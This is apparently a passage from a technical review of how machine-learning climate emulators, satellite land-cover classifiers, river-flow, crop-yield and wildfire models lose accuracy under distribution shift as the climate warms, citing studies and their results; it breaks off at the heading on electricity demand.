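If S and C rise together, every rule with a + b = 0.9 K gives the same warming. The physics-based models correspond roughly to a = 0.6 K and b = 0.3 K, and ACE2 to a = 0 K and b = 0.9 K. If carbon dioxide is fixed, C stays at 0, so the rule for the physics-based models gives 0.6 K of warming and the rule for ACE2 gives none.

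Ocean temperatures also vary from year to year, which gives a network some chance to learn their separate effect. But Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that the trend in ocean temperature is small compared with this variation and the seasonal cycle. They conclude that versions of ACE2 with carbon dioxide as an input appear to rely more on its steady rise than on ocean temperature.

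The shortcut does little harm while carbon dioxide and ocean temperature keep rising together, so tests on recent years are unlikely to reveal it. It matters in projections where the two diverge, for example if carbon dioxide falls while the ocean is still warm. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS do not take carbon dioxide as an input, so they cannot use this shortcut.

### Training without the shortcut

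Withholding carbon dioxide from a network's inputs removes the shortcut but does not make the network use the ocean instead, as ACE2.1's weak warming shows. Yermakov and colleagues tried to correct this with "masking". At each training step, they hid up to 20 of the 43 inputs at random and marked which ones were missing. The network still had to predict every variable, so it could not depend too heavily on any single input.

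They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from all the temperature fields, supplied it as a separate input and added it back to the output. The network then only had to predict how each place differed from the average. The table gives the RMSE of yearly global near-surface temperature for 2015–2024.

| Training method | 1° grid, one model | 4° grid, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
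| Neither change | 0.30 K | 0.51 K |
| Masking only | 0.51 K | 0.48 K |
| Mean removal only | 0.40 K | 0.26 K |
| Both | 0.27 K | 0.17 K |

On the finer grid, the combination was only slightly better than no change, and a difference that small between single models could be due to chance. The results on the coarser grid are more convincing because Yermakov and colleagues trained five models for each method, and the improvement was much larger than the differences between models trained with the same method. Most of the improvement came from removing the mean. Even with both changes, the models warmed about 0.2 K a decade too slowly, and masking made predictions of total atmospheric water worse.

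Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, changed the training data instead. They used a physics-based model to run nine five-year simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 K a year. Every 30 days, they reset carbon dioxide to a random level between one quarter and four times a central value, so neither ocean temperature nor carbon dioxide could serve as a proxy for the other.

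They then trained a new version of ACE on these runs together with more conventional simulations. It responded realistically to a 4 K warmer ocean and to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, where earlier versions had failed at both, and it used about 25% fewer training samples. It is therefore an exception to Gavin's judgement that emulators do not yet have a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide. But the method works only for emulators of physics-based models, because no such record exists for the real atmosphere. The emulator also inherits the errors of the model it imitates.

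### Unfamiliar emissions

Some emulators predict monthly temperature and rainfall directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. In *Do machine learning climate models work in changing climate dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four of these emulators on simulations from five physics-based climate models in the ClimateSet collection. They compared every result with a baseline test on a medium-emission scenario.

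When the emulators trained on 1850–2014 predicted 2015–2023, their errors were mostly similar to or lower than the baseline errors. This is mildly reassuring for near-term use, but the comparison favours the near-term predictions because the baseline test runs to 2100. It does not show that the emulators no longer lose accuracy as the climate changes.

Some models did worse on an emission scenario when it was left out of their training. For U-Net, an image-processing network, the temperature error rose by 28–69% when the highest-emission scenario was left out and by 45–67% when the lowest was. The error fell by 11–25% when the omitted scenario was between those extremes. The error of ConvLSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, changed by no more than about 4% in any of these tests. U-Net's larger errors at both extremes suggest that the difficulty is in going outside the range of the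 training scenarios, rather than in heat itself. These results matter for planning based on long-term projections, but they do not apply to weather forecasts.

### Attributing wildfires to climate change

Event attribution estimates how much climate change has altered the likelihood of an extreme event, and courts use these estimates when deciding who is liable for damage. To do this with machine learning, researchers train a model on past events, then change its climate inputs and see how the predicted risk changes. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) examines this method using 17,910 daily records of Californian wildfires from 2003 to 2020. It defines extreme fire growth as more than 10,000 acres (about 40 km²) in a day.

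The true effect of climate change on a real fire is unknown, so Chou and colleagues also created artificial data with known probabilities. Calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, averaged 0.0013 in a pre-industrial climate and 0.0063 in an end-of-century climate with very high emissions. Both climates are outside the training record, so this roughly fivefold difference does not mean that errors will grow that much from today's level.

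The future climate was also much further from the training data. Chou and colleagues measured this with the proxy-A distance, which depends on how well a classifier can tell two datasets apart. The distance from the present was 0.41 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.38 for the future one. The usual formula for this distance is 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate), which implies that the classifier was right about 60% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second.

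Choosing a good model also became harder. In the pre-industrial test, calibration error correlated at 0.76 with the error in the attribution estimate, so calibration error was a useful guide to which model to trust. In the future climate, the correlation fell to 0.36.

Attribution has other problems even in the present climate. On 67% of the days with extreme fire growth, models with similar accuracy differed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. When Chou and colleagues combined all the days, the models gave the same direction, so the researchers recommend using only such combined estimates.

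Even within the observed record, average calibration error was about 35 times higher on the hottest days than on the coolest. Unfamiliar heat may not be the only cause, because extreme fire growth is probably more common in hot weather, which leaves more room for error. But as the climate warms, a fire model in use today will have to make predictions for more of these hot days, so its average error could rise even if its accuracy at each temperature stays the same.

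## Do satellite-image models go out of date as vegetation and land cover change?

Maps of broad land-cover classes have mostly stayed accurate when researchers applied a classifier to images taken one to five years from its training images, but maps of individual crops or tree species have often become less accurate. No test so far separates the effect of climate change from the effects of weather, sensors, labels and land use.

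### How an earlier spring changes the label

Land-cover classifiers can recognise vegetation because green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. A common greenness index compares the two:

greenness = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense canopy that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red has an NDVI of 0.2. Many classifiers use the way these values change through the year. Winter wheat is green in early spring and turns yellow in July, while a broadleaf wood comes into leaf later and stays green until autumn.

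Suppose the greenness of a wood in spring follows the curve

G(t) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/8))

Here t is the day of the year and t₀ is the midpoint of leaf-out. A simple classifier uses one image from day 120 (30 April) and labels anything greener than 0.4 as winter wheat and everything else as woodland. If t₀ is day 130, the wood has a greenness of 0.33 on day 120, and the classifier labels it correctly. If leaf-out moves ten days earlier, the greenness on the same date is 0.50, and the classifier labels the wood as wheat.

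The wood crosses the threshold once leaf-out comes 4.5 days earlier. Because leaf-out dates vary from year to year, the errors would become more frequent gradually. If the date has a standard deviation of five days, the classifier initially mislabels this wood in about 19% of years. If the average date then moves two days earlier over a decade, that share rises to 31%. An operator would see a few more years with errors and could easily attribute them to the weather.

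Using images from early July removes the problem, because the wood then has a greenness of 0.80 whether it came into leaf on day 120 or day 130, and the wheat is already turning yellow. An earlier spring therefore matters more if the classifier relies on the few weeks when greenness changes fastest.

### Later years and new places

Satellite-image models can do much worse on unfamiliar images. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of satellite images and then adapted to particular tasks. The tests covered 11 tasks and five kinds of shift, including new periods, places, scales and sensors. The models consistently did about 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their size, design or training method. (The first version of the abstract gave 15–20%.) The geospatial models were about as robust as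 general-purpose image models and networks trained only on labelled examples.

The 20% figure combines all five kinds of shift, so it is not an estimate of ageing. An agency that keeps mapping the same region with the same satellite faces only the shift in time. Robustness to one kind of shift may also be a poor guide to robustness to another. When Doerksen and Kerner retrained every layer of each model for the task, each of the top three models came first on only one or two kinds of shift.

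In *ChronoEarth-492K*, Si, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of time and place separately. They used images from Hyperion, a NASA instrument that recorded the land in narrow colour bands from 2001 to 2017, with labels from the European land-cover map CORINE. They trained models on images from 2001–2012 and tested them on images from the same period, from 2013–2017, from new places, and from new places in 2013–2017. The scores below are mean average precision, which reaches 100 if a model always ranks images that contain a class above images that don't.

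| Model | Same years and places | Later years | New places | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESSViT | 84.1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| SpectralViT | 84.0 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| SpectralViT, no pretraining | 74.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| DOFA | 70.1 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| HyperSigma | 60.0 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 49.2 |

All eight models in the study lost more performance in new places than in later years. LESSViT still lost 16 points in later years, about three-quarters of its loss in new places, even though the midpoints of the training and test periods were only eight or nine years apart.

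The two best models lost the most, as the most accurate networks did on the yearbook portraits. They still ranked above the other six on later years, though they swapped places, and the other six kept their order. LESSViT and SpectralViT had an advantage that a deployed model would lack, because Si and colleagues pretrained both, without labels, on the whole image collection, including images from 2013–2017. A model never trained on images from those years might have lost more.

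Several things besides climate could explain the loss. Hyperion had been working for more than a decade by the test years, so its measurements may have changed in ways the researchers' corrections missed. Land use changed too. The scores also combine all five test years, so they cannot show whether accuracy fell steadily, as it would under slow drift, or dropped as soon as the training years ended.

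A shorter test found almost no loss in mapping. In *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection*, Vincent, Ponce and Aubry (2024) trained models on monthly images and labels from 2018 and tested them on 2019, using 55 areas around the world. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true area of each class, with 100 for a perfect map. Their own model scored 60.5 with no shift in time or place, 61.7 on the later year and 38.5 in new areas. Across all the methods they tested, new areas lowered the score by an average of 32%.

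The same model's score for finding pixels where land cover had changed fell from 22.4 to 15.3 in the later year. Part of that drop may come from the test itself. The model received 24 months of images in the test without a shift but only 12 in the test on 2019, and Vincent and colleagues show that it does better with longer series. Methods that process one image at a time are unaffected by a shorter series, and their scores fell by less, about 16–21%. The scores of two methods that compare pairs of images fell by only 4–6%. Some loss in detecting change seems real, but the drop from 22.4 to 15.3 probably exaggerates it. Changes are also very rare in these data, at 1.3% of pixels a month, so the scores depend on few examples.

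### Maps that stayed accurate

The strongest evidence of stability comes from Maine. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate cultivated land from everything else. They used Google's AlphaEarth, which summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel as an "embedding", a list of 64 numbers. The labels came from the US Department of Agriculture's annual crop map. A classifier trained on 2023 scored between 92.5% and 93.8% in every year from 2018 to 2023. Classifiers trained and tested on the same year scored between 93.4% and 94.3%, so using the 2023 classifier for every year lowered scores only slightly.

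The weakest year was 2019, when the 2023 classifier scored about 92.5% and one trained on 2019 data scored 93.4%. Mughees and colleagues checked whether cloud cover explained the lower scores, but 2018, one of the best years, had been cloudier. They found no other explanation.

Overall accuracy can be high here even for a poor map, because a map that labelled no land as cultivated would have scored about 82% on the 2023 test areas. Balanced accuracy, which gives cultivated and other land equal weight, was about 91–92% for classifiers tested on their own year. Across all pairs of training and test years, it ranged from about 86% to 92%, so in a few pairs it was up to five or six points lower than in same-year tests.

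Google released AlphaEarth in 2025, so the network that made the embeddings may have trained on images from every year in the test. Only the small classifier that uses those embeddings is known to have been tested on years missing from its training data. The result supports reusing that classifier while Google keeps supplying new embeddings. It is weaker evidence that the network would stay accurate if Google stopped updating it.

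An older classifier could also map broad classes across Europe. In *Reducing the labeling burden in time-series mapping using Common Ground*, Singh, Slingsby and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Landsat 8 satellite images from 2015 and applied it unchanged to images from 2018. They used almost 34,000 points from a European field survey, grouped into eight classes such as cropland and woodland. The old classifier had an average F1 score of 0.69 (1 is perfect), the same as one trained on 2018 labels. The labels are better than those in the Maine test because surveyors had visited the sites, but this test spans only three years.

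In Senegal, the result depended on what was being mapped. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEarth with TESSERA, a similar product, and with ordinary series of satellite measurements. The table gives accuracy on 2019 labels for classifiers trained on data from 2019 and from 2018.

| Map and input | Trained on 2019 | Trained on 2018 |
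|---|---|---|
| Land cover, TESSERA | 97% | 96% |
| Land cover, AlphaEarth | 94% | 94% |
| Land cover, satellite series | 96% | 81% |
| Crop type, TESSERA | 69% | 63% |
| Crop type, AlphaEarth | 58% | 36% |
| Crop type, satellite series | 65% | 16% |

The land-cover maps transferred almost perfectly from 2018 to 2019 with either kind of embedding. The test was fairly easy, though. The two years have exactly the same number of labelled areas for water, shrubland, bare soil, wetland and buildings, so the classifiers were probably tested on many of the places they had trained on.

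The transfer to 2021 was less successful. Classifiers trained on 2018 and 2019 data scored about 85% on 2021 land cover, while those trained on 2021 data with embeddings scored 91%. Lisaius and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the drop, because the 2021 survey had nearly three times as many labelled areas and used additional classes. These data cannot separate the effect of the survey from that of changes in the land.

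### Crops and invasive trees

Crop maps transferred much worse than land-cover maps in Senegal, even over a single year. The classifier that used the satellite series did worse than the 20% expected from guessing among the five crops. Farmers in the region mostly alternate groundnuts and millet, so a classifier that had learned to recognise particular soils or fields would tend to name last year's crop, which could explain a score that low. Inconsistent labels are another likely cause. Surveyors recorded a second crop in 78% of groundnut fields in 2018 and in none in 2019.

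Singh and colleagues found a moderate drop in performance when they used an older classifier to map invasive wattle, gum and pine trees in South Africa. A classifier trained on Sentinel-2 satellite images from 2018 had an F1 score of 0.43 in 2023, compared with 0.51 for one trained on 2023 labels. With a more advanced classifier, the scores were 0.50 and 0.57.

Those images were taken five years apart, but also in different months, the first set in September and the second in November, so the plants were probably at different stages of growth. The team also repeated the test with images from two different airborne instruments, and the old classifiers failed almost completely, with an F1 score of 0.01. Rescaling the brightness of the images raised the score to between 0.32 and 0.36. In this case, changing the sensor hurt performance far more than five years of change on the ground.

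Fine-grained classes are more vulnerable because the differences between them are smaller. Water and forest look different in almost any year, but two crops may differ mainly in when they turn green. A shift in the growing season, a dry year or a new sensor can easily change the images by more than that difference.

### What a few years can reveal

Five years is a short time for climate drift. If leaf-out advances by two days a decade, it moves by one day over the five-year Maine test. In the earlier example, that raises the wood's greenness on 30 April from 0.33 to 0.35, still below the threshold of 0.4. A classifier that lost a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy each year would lose half a point over the same test. That is less than the difference in accuracy in Maine between a classifier trained and tested on 2018 and one trained and tested on 2019. At that rate, the loss would reach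 2.5 points over 25 years.

Errors in the labels make small losses even harder to find. Mughees and colleagues asked two people to interpret detailed images of 385 points in one part of Maine without seeing the official crop map. Their agreed labels matched the map at 91.7% of the points. The classifier was trained on that map but matched their labels more often, at 95.3% of the points, probably because it smoothed over scattered mistakes in the map. Label errors of that size could hide a slow decline of a few tenths of a percentage point, especially if the mapping agency changed its methods in the meantime.

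Short tests provide good evidence about how changes in the timing of the seasons affect these models, because that timing varies more from one year to the next than its average shifts in a decade. If leaf-out is typically five days early or late, a classifier that works in both early and late years has already handled a shift that the trend would take about 25 years to produce. The stable results in Maine are therefore a good reason to expect that slightly earlier springs will do little harm to maps of this kind.

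These results are less reassuring about changes that accumulate, such as forest turning to scrub, than about variation that can reverse the next year, such as an early spring. Mughees and colleagues point out that their test did not cover changes in crop calendars either.

Broad land-cover classes leave out much of this change by design. A field that switches from potatoes to maize, for example, is still classed as cultivated. The maps therefore stay valid for longer, but a stable score cannot show whether the model would detect a gradual change within a class.

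Mughees and colleagues suggest that AlphaEarth's embeddings change little from year to year, which may explain both why an old classifier keeps working on them and why, as other researchers have reported, they contain less information about what has changed. In Senegal, however, AlphaEarth maps showed 6–11% of the land switching into or out of cropland between pairs of years, compared with 2–3% for TESSERA. Lisaius and colleagues expected no more than 2–3% a year. The two products had similar accuracy on land cover, so accuracy alone would not have shown which one tracked change more believably.

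### A classifier that may have learned the year

A model can also appear to follow a slow ecological change while partly recognising when the image was taken. In *Monitoring Pasture Restoration from Satellite Image Time Series*, Sartorius, Randahl and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether Swedish pastures had been restored, using summer images of 1,397 pastures from 2018 to 2025. They labelled each pasture "not restored" in its first available year and "restored" in its last. The best network reached 88% accuracy.

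Every pasture in the data was eventually restored, so most early images had one label and most late images had the other. To test whether an image's date could be inferred from its contents, the researchers trained a network to predict the year with the pasture blacked out. It reached an F1 score of 0.72 from the surroundings alone, compared with about 0.125 for guessing among eight years. With only the pasture visible, it scored 0.49.

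Sartorius and colleagues also applied one of their restoration classifiers, which had 86% accuracy, to each stage of the restoration. It labelled very few pastures as restored in the early years and almost 90% in the final year, when all of them had been restored. A good classifier should produce this pattern, but so would one that had only learned to tell recent images from old ones.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the monthly summaries with three randomly chosen summer images and relaxed the cloud filter. The score for naming the year fell to between 0.24 and 0.30, and accuracy on restoration fell from 86% to 76%. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier must have been using more than the year. But the images still contained some information about the year, which may have contributed to the 76% accuracy. They also contained less information about the pasture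 than the monthly summaries did, so weakening the year shortcut may explain only part of the ten-point drop.

If such a classifier stayed in use, it might label neglected pastures as restored because their images looked recent. The surest way to check is to include pastures that nobody restored, but the Swedish data had none. The problem resembles that of the climate emulator that used carbon dioxide to identify the year, although this classifier had no input variable that obviously indicated the year.

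### How much of the loss comes from the climate?

None of these studies separates the effect of climate change from other causes. The signals that identified the year in Sweden could include warmer summers or earlier growth, but also one year's drought, the number of clear days or a change in data processing. In 2022, for example, the operators of Sentinel-2 added a constant offset to the pixel values. When Sartorius and colleagues applied that offset before filtering out clouds, the number of usable images showed an artificial trend, so they filtered the images without the offset.

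Each of the other tests leaves at least one alternative explanation open. The Hyperion images cover 17 years with a single instrument, but the instrument aged while the land changed. The European survey used one satellite and reliable labels, but found no loss of accuracy. In South Africa, the images differed in month as well as year, and in Senegal the survey methods changed.

A fairer comparison would use one stable sensor and places where land cover had stayed the same. Researchers could then check whether errors rise in unusually early springs and whether those springs become more common. If errors also rose in years when spring came at the usual time, the sensor, the labels or some other change would be a more likely cause.

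### Confidence that stays too high

An operator who has no recent labels can use the model's confidence as a warning sign only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 152 papers on geospatial foundation models reported a measure of calibration.

They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding, and left them unchanged apart from a small classifier on top. Some had trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. The researchers then simulated clouds and other atmospheric and sensor effects of increasing severity. Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into groups by confidence:

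ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b. If a model is 90% confident about every image but right about only 60% of them, its ECE is 0.30.

On clean images, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were almost as well calibrated as those trained on photographs, and vice versa: in the two datasets where all of them received the same ordinary colour images, their average expected calibration errors were 0.023 and 0.024. Under fairly heavy simulated cloud, both groups became overconfident, and the average error rose to 0.44 for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for those trained on photographs.

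Neither temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's confidence scores by the same factor, nor averaging several models corrected the calibration error caused by cloud. A third method roughly halved that error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also let the models decline to answer when their confidence was low, but under the heaviest cloud the models still answered in almost every case, even though their average accuracy fell to 15%.

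The specialised encoders' embeddings changed less when the images deteriorated, but lost just as much useful information. A stable embedding therefore does not prove that a model is robust, which is another reason to be cautious about products whose embeddings change little between years.

Simulated cloud is a poor substitute for a warmer climate because cloud hides the ground, while an earlier spring leaves the image clear. Confidence may not be more useful in that case. A wood with a greenness of 0.50 on 30 April looks like an ordinary wheat field to the simple classifier, so the classifier could mislabel it with high confidence, and a detector of unusual images could miss it.

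## What is known about flood, crop, fire and electricity forecasts and about cameras on the ground?

River forecasts have been tested most directly for slow drift. Researchers trained models on weather and river flow from 1960–1990 and tested them on flows measured after 2000, when the climate was warmer. The model that started out most accurate, a neural network, lost more accuracy than its competitors but still finished about level with the best of them. Tests of crop, fire and electricity forecasts and of cameras on the ground cover single years, short periods or unfamiliar places, so they are only indirect evidence of what decades of warming would do.

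| Use | Most relevant kind of test | Evidence on long-term drift |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | Later, warmer decades | Direct |
| Crop yield | Whole years held out, including a severe drought | Indirect |
| Fire spread | One later season | Indirect and weak |
| Electricity demand | Hot and cold spells within a few years of training | Indirect |
| Ground-level cameras | New places or seasons | Indirect |

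### How a network turns weather into river flow

A river model predicts the flow at a gauge from the weather over the catchment, the land that drains to the gauge. Many researchers now use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. To predict one day's flow, it typically reads a year of daily rain, temperature and other weather, along with fixed facts about the catchment such as its soil and slope.

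Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) set out the steps in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. Each day the network updates a set of memory cells, c, and computes an output, h, from each one:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is new information from the day's weather. The three "gates" f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the day's weather and its own previous outputs. They control how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters and how much of the memory affects the prediction. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the outputs.

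The memory lets the model account for water that reaches the river late. If f stays at 0.98 and nothing new enters, a cell keeps about half its value after 34 days, which is long enough to carry information about late-winter snow into spring. But the training doesn't require any cell to track real snow.

In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on a snowy catchment, using only precipitation and temperature as inputs, and then ran it with no precipitation. It still produced low flows in winter and high flows in the snowmelt season. Groundwater can feed a river for a while without rain, but a snowmelt flood requires snow. The network had probably learned that high flows follow the first warm weather of the year. That rule works as long as every winter brings snow, so a good score on past years would not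 reveal the problem. After a winter with little snow, such a network could wrongly forecast a flood.

Researchers have also tested models by raising the temperature in their inputs while leaving the rainfall unchanged. More water should then evaporate and less should reach the river, except where melting glaciers add to the flow. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2025) review such tests and report that LSTMs sometimes respond in the opposite direction to what hydrologists expect. An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments, for example, predicted more total flow in six of them as temperatures rose, while three process-based models predicted less in all 15.

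A network trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this apparent mistake in only 27, and 17 of those had some permanent snow or ice. One likely reason is that a broad training set includes warm catchments that resemble the future of cooler ones. But Bohl and colleagues cite another team that added catchments and found no improvement in physical realism.

### Rivers in a warmer Central Europe

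Bohl and colleagues then tested models on observed warming. They trained the models on data from 1960–1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps and tested them on data from 2000–2023. The midpoints of these periods are about 36 years apart. They compared an LSTM with HBV, a conceptual model that tracks water through stores such as snow, soil and groundwater, and with a hybrid of the two.

The LSTM was the most accurate model in the cold period, but it lost more accuracy in the warm period than HBV or the hybrid did. The hybrid was then about as accurate as the LSTM, both across all flows and for floods and droughts. The same happened with the yearbook portraits, where the model that scored best on old data lost the most accuracy but did not fall behind the others.

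The exception was catchments dominated by snow, where all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy and the LSTM remained the most accurate in every period. HBV's physical structure gave it no obvious protection there, perhaps because it represents snow very simply. Models like HBV usually calculate each day's melt from air temperature alone, using a factor that researchers fit to past data.

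The study is direct evidence that these models become less accurate in later, warmer decades, but warming may not account for the whole loss. The cold-period scores come from the same years as the training data, and a flexible network can learn peculiarities of those years. Part of the network's larger loss could therefore be overfitting, which would appear in any new period. Dams are an unlikely explanation, because Bohl and colleagues excluded catchments whose reservoirs could hold more than a tenth of the yearly flow. In heavily managed rivers, changes in how operators release water would add to the drift.

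Operators who retrain a river model every few years will never face a 36-year gap, so their more urgent problem may be floods larger than any the model can predict.

### A ceiling on the largest floods

Frame and colleagues tested whether LSTMs could predict floods larger than any in their training data. They measured a flood's size by its return period. A flood with a 25-year return period has a 4% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Using data from 498 American catchments, they trained models on years when the largest flood had a return period of five years or less, then tested them on years with bigger floods. In the original results, the LSTM was better than two traditional models under almost all conditions, and they concluded that the common worry about data-driven models in extreme events was wrong.

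Frame, Kratzert and colleagues later found that their code had split the training and test years at the wrong date, and they corrected the results in *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (2023). The LSTM was still better than the Sacramento model, a conceptual model trained on the same years, but the two now lost accuracy at similar rates as floods became rarer. For floods with return periods above 25 years, the US National Water Model was the most accurate. It had an advantage, however, because its developers had calibrated it on 2009–2013, which is within the test period, without leaving out large floods.

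The corrected test therefore supports a weaker claim than the original, that an LSTM predicts unfamiliar floods at least as well as one conceptual model. But *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later teams, which also withheld large floods, found that hybrid models beat LSTMs on the most extreme events, in one case only slightly.

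Baste and colleagues also examined a limit that follows from the equations. If the predicted flow Q is a weighted sum of outputs, with weights w_k and a constant b, and no output can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, then

Q ≤ b + Σ |w_k|

No amount of rain can raise the prediction above this value. For LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments, the limit averaged 73 mm a day (the flow expressed as a depth of water over the whole catchment). The networks therefore could not reproduce a flood of 183 mm a day that was in their training data.

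In practice the LSTMs' ceiling was even lower, at 60 mm a day, when Baste and colleagues replaced the rain on very wet days with statistical estimates of rarer storms. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, far more than is realistic, did not produce a higher prediction. In the three catchments with the strongest response, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than a 50-year storm. The LSTMs' predicted peak flow rose by 6%, and a hybrid model's rose by 51%. The hybrid's response is more believable because real catchments tend to shed a growing share of the rain as the ground fills with water.

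A larger network trained on both Swiss and American data reached 110 mm a day, even though its training data included values up to 299 mm. Baste and colleagues suspect that the training method contributes to this shortfall as well as the network's design, because very large floods are too rare to have much influence on the average error.

This is stronger evidence of a ceiling than the nearly linear errors of AI weather models on record heat, because the limit follows from the network's weights. The ceiling was there from the first day of use, so climate change did not cause it, but more floods will reach it where heavy downpours become more intense. This would barely affect ordinary scores, because such floods are rare. Across all catchments, flows exceeded 73 mm a day only 66 times in the ten training years, or about 0.01% of the data. Twice as many such days would still make up only 0.02%.

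### Crop yields in years left out of training

Yield models predict the harvest per hectare from weather, satellite images or both. As the climate warms, their inputs include more heat and drought. Farmers also change the relationship between weather and yield when they plant new varieties, irrigate or sow earlier. Chakravarty (2025) notes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* that most models have not been tested on places and periods outside their training data.

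*YieldSAT*, by Miranda, Pathak and colleagues, measured how much harder it is to predict crop yields in an unfamiliar year, using combine-harvester yield maps from 2,173 fields in Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Germany. For Argentine soybeans, an LSTM using satellite images had an RMSE of 0.64 tonnes per hectare on unseen fields from a mixture of years. When the researchers held out one whole year at a time, the RMSE rose by a third to 0.85. R², the share of the variation in yield that the model explains, fell from 0.72 to 0.50, with a spread of ±0.50 between years, so some years were evidently much harder to predict than others.

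In the same test, accuracy fell less for Argentine wheat, with an R² of 0.77. For soybeans, a group of five networks that also used neighbouring pixels raised the R² on unseen years to 0.63. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the crop and the model.

Holding out each year in turn does not test for a trend. When Miranda and colleagues held out 2020, the model could train on harvests from before and after that year, but an operator has only the earlier ones.

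*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) shows how the choice of years affects a simple forecast, the average yield of each crop. The RMSE was 0.78 tonnes per hectare when the average included years before and after the test year, and 0.94 when it included only earlier years. Yields had risen steadily, so the average of earlier years was too low. The paper attributes the rise to better varieties, growing area and farming practices. A linear trend over time was more accurate than every machine-learning model that did not have the year as an input. Such a strong trend would make it hard to detect the effect of a slowly changing climate in the model's errors.

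In *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026) trained models on American corn harvests from 1980–2011 and tested them on 2012, when a severe drought cut the national yield by about 13%. The models received the actual weather from April to early November, so a poor weather forecast cannot explain their errors.

The best model, a neural network called VITA, had a root-mean-square error of 27.1 bushels per acre in the 2012 drought and 20.0 in 2013, a normal year. Lasso, a simple linear method, had errors of 31.4 and 23.9 in the same years. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did much worse than either in the drought, with an error of 37.9.

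This difference barely shows in R². VITA scored 0.56 in the 2012 drought and 0.58 in 2013, a normal year, so an operator tracking only R² would have concluded that the drought made no difference. R² compares the errors with the variation between counties, and both were larger in the drought. The published scores imply that county yields had a standard deviation of about 41 bushels in 2012 and 31 in 2013.

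Gupta and colleagues also trained Lasso on 80% of the 2012 data and tested it on the rest. Its RMSE was 19.0, about 40% lower than after training on earlier years. Much of the error in the drought therefore came from a lack of relevant training examples, although counties in the same year also share other conditions, which makes them easier to predict from one another.

Giving more weight to earlier bad years did not reliably reduce error. For a method called TrAdaBoost, the extra weight alone raised the RMSE from 31.7 to 32.4, but combining it with fewer weather inputs lowered the RMSE to 28.2. VITA did not improve with similar changes.

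A single drought suggests how more frequent droughts would affect a model's average error, though it cannot show whether the model is ageing. If VITA's error is 27.1 bushels in drought years and 20.0 in all others, an increase in droughts from one year in ten to two in ten would raise its long-run RMSE only from 20.8 to 21.6, but farmers and insurers would face the larger error twice as often.

### Fire seasons and fuel

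Fire models estimate where a fire will spread or how likely one is to start. Hotter, drier weather changes their inputs, and so do changes in fuel. Decades of putting out fires let dead wood build up, while a recent fire leaves little to burn. Like the fire-risk model that lacks soil moisture, a model without good information on fuel would face concept shift, even in a stable climate.

*DailyWildfireCAN* (2026) tested a model that predicts next-day fire spread in Canada. The researchers trained ten versions on data from 2017–2023, leaving out a different region each time, and scored them with AUC-PR, which reaches 1 if a model always ranks the pixels that burn above those that don't. The versions averaged 0.304 on the regions left out of their training. An ensemble of all ten scored 0.285 on the 2024 season, which none had trained on.

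The paper warns against attributing this small difference to the passage of time. Averaging several models usually improves a score, so the ensemble may hide a larger loss. However, the AUC-PR of random guessing equals the share of pixels that burn, so a model's score can fall when fewer pixels burn in the test set, even if the model is as good as before. The comparison also covers only one later season, which is not enough to show a trend.

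The Californian attribution study by Chou and colleagues offers somewhat better evidence that fire models perform worse in heat, because calibration was far worse on the hottest days. Researchers could separate the effects of weather and fuel by comparing a fixed model's errors in early and late years on days with similar heat, wind and dryness. If the errors were still larger in the later years, changes in fuel, firefighting or fire records would be more likely causes than a shift in the weather inputs.

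### Electricity demand

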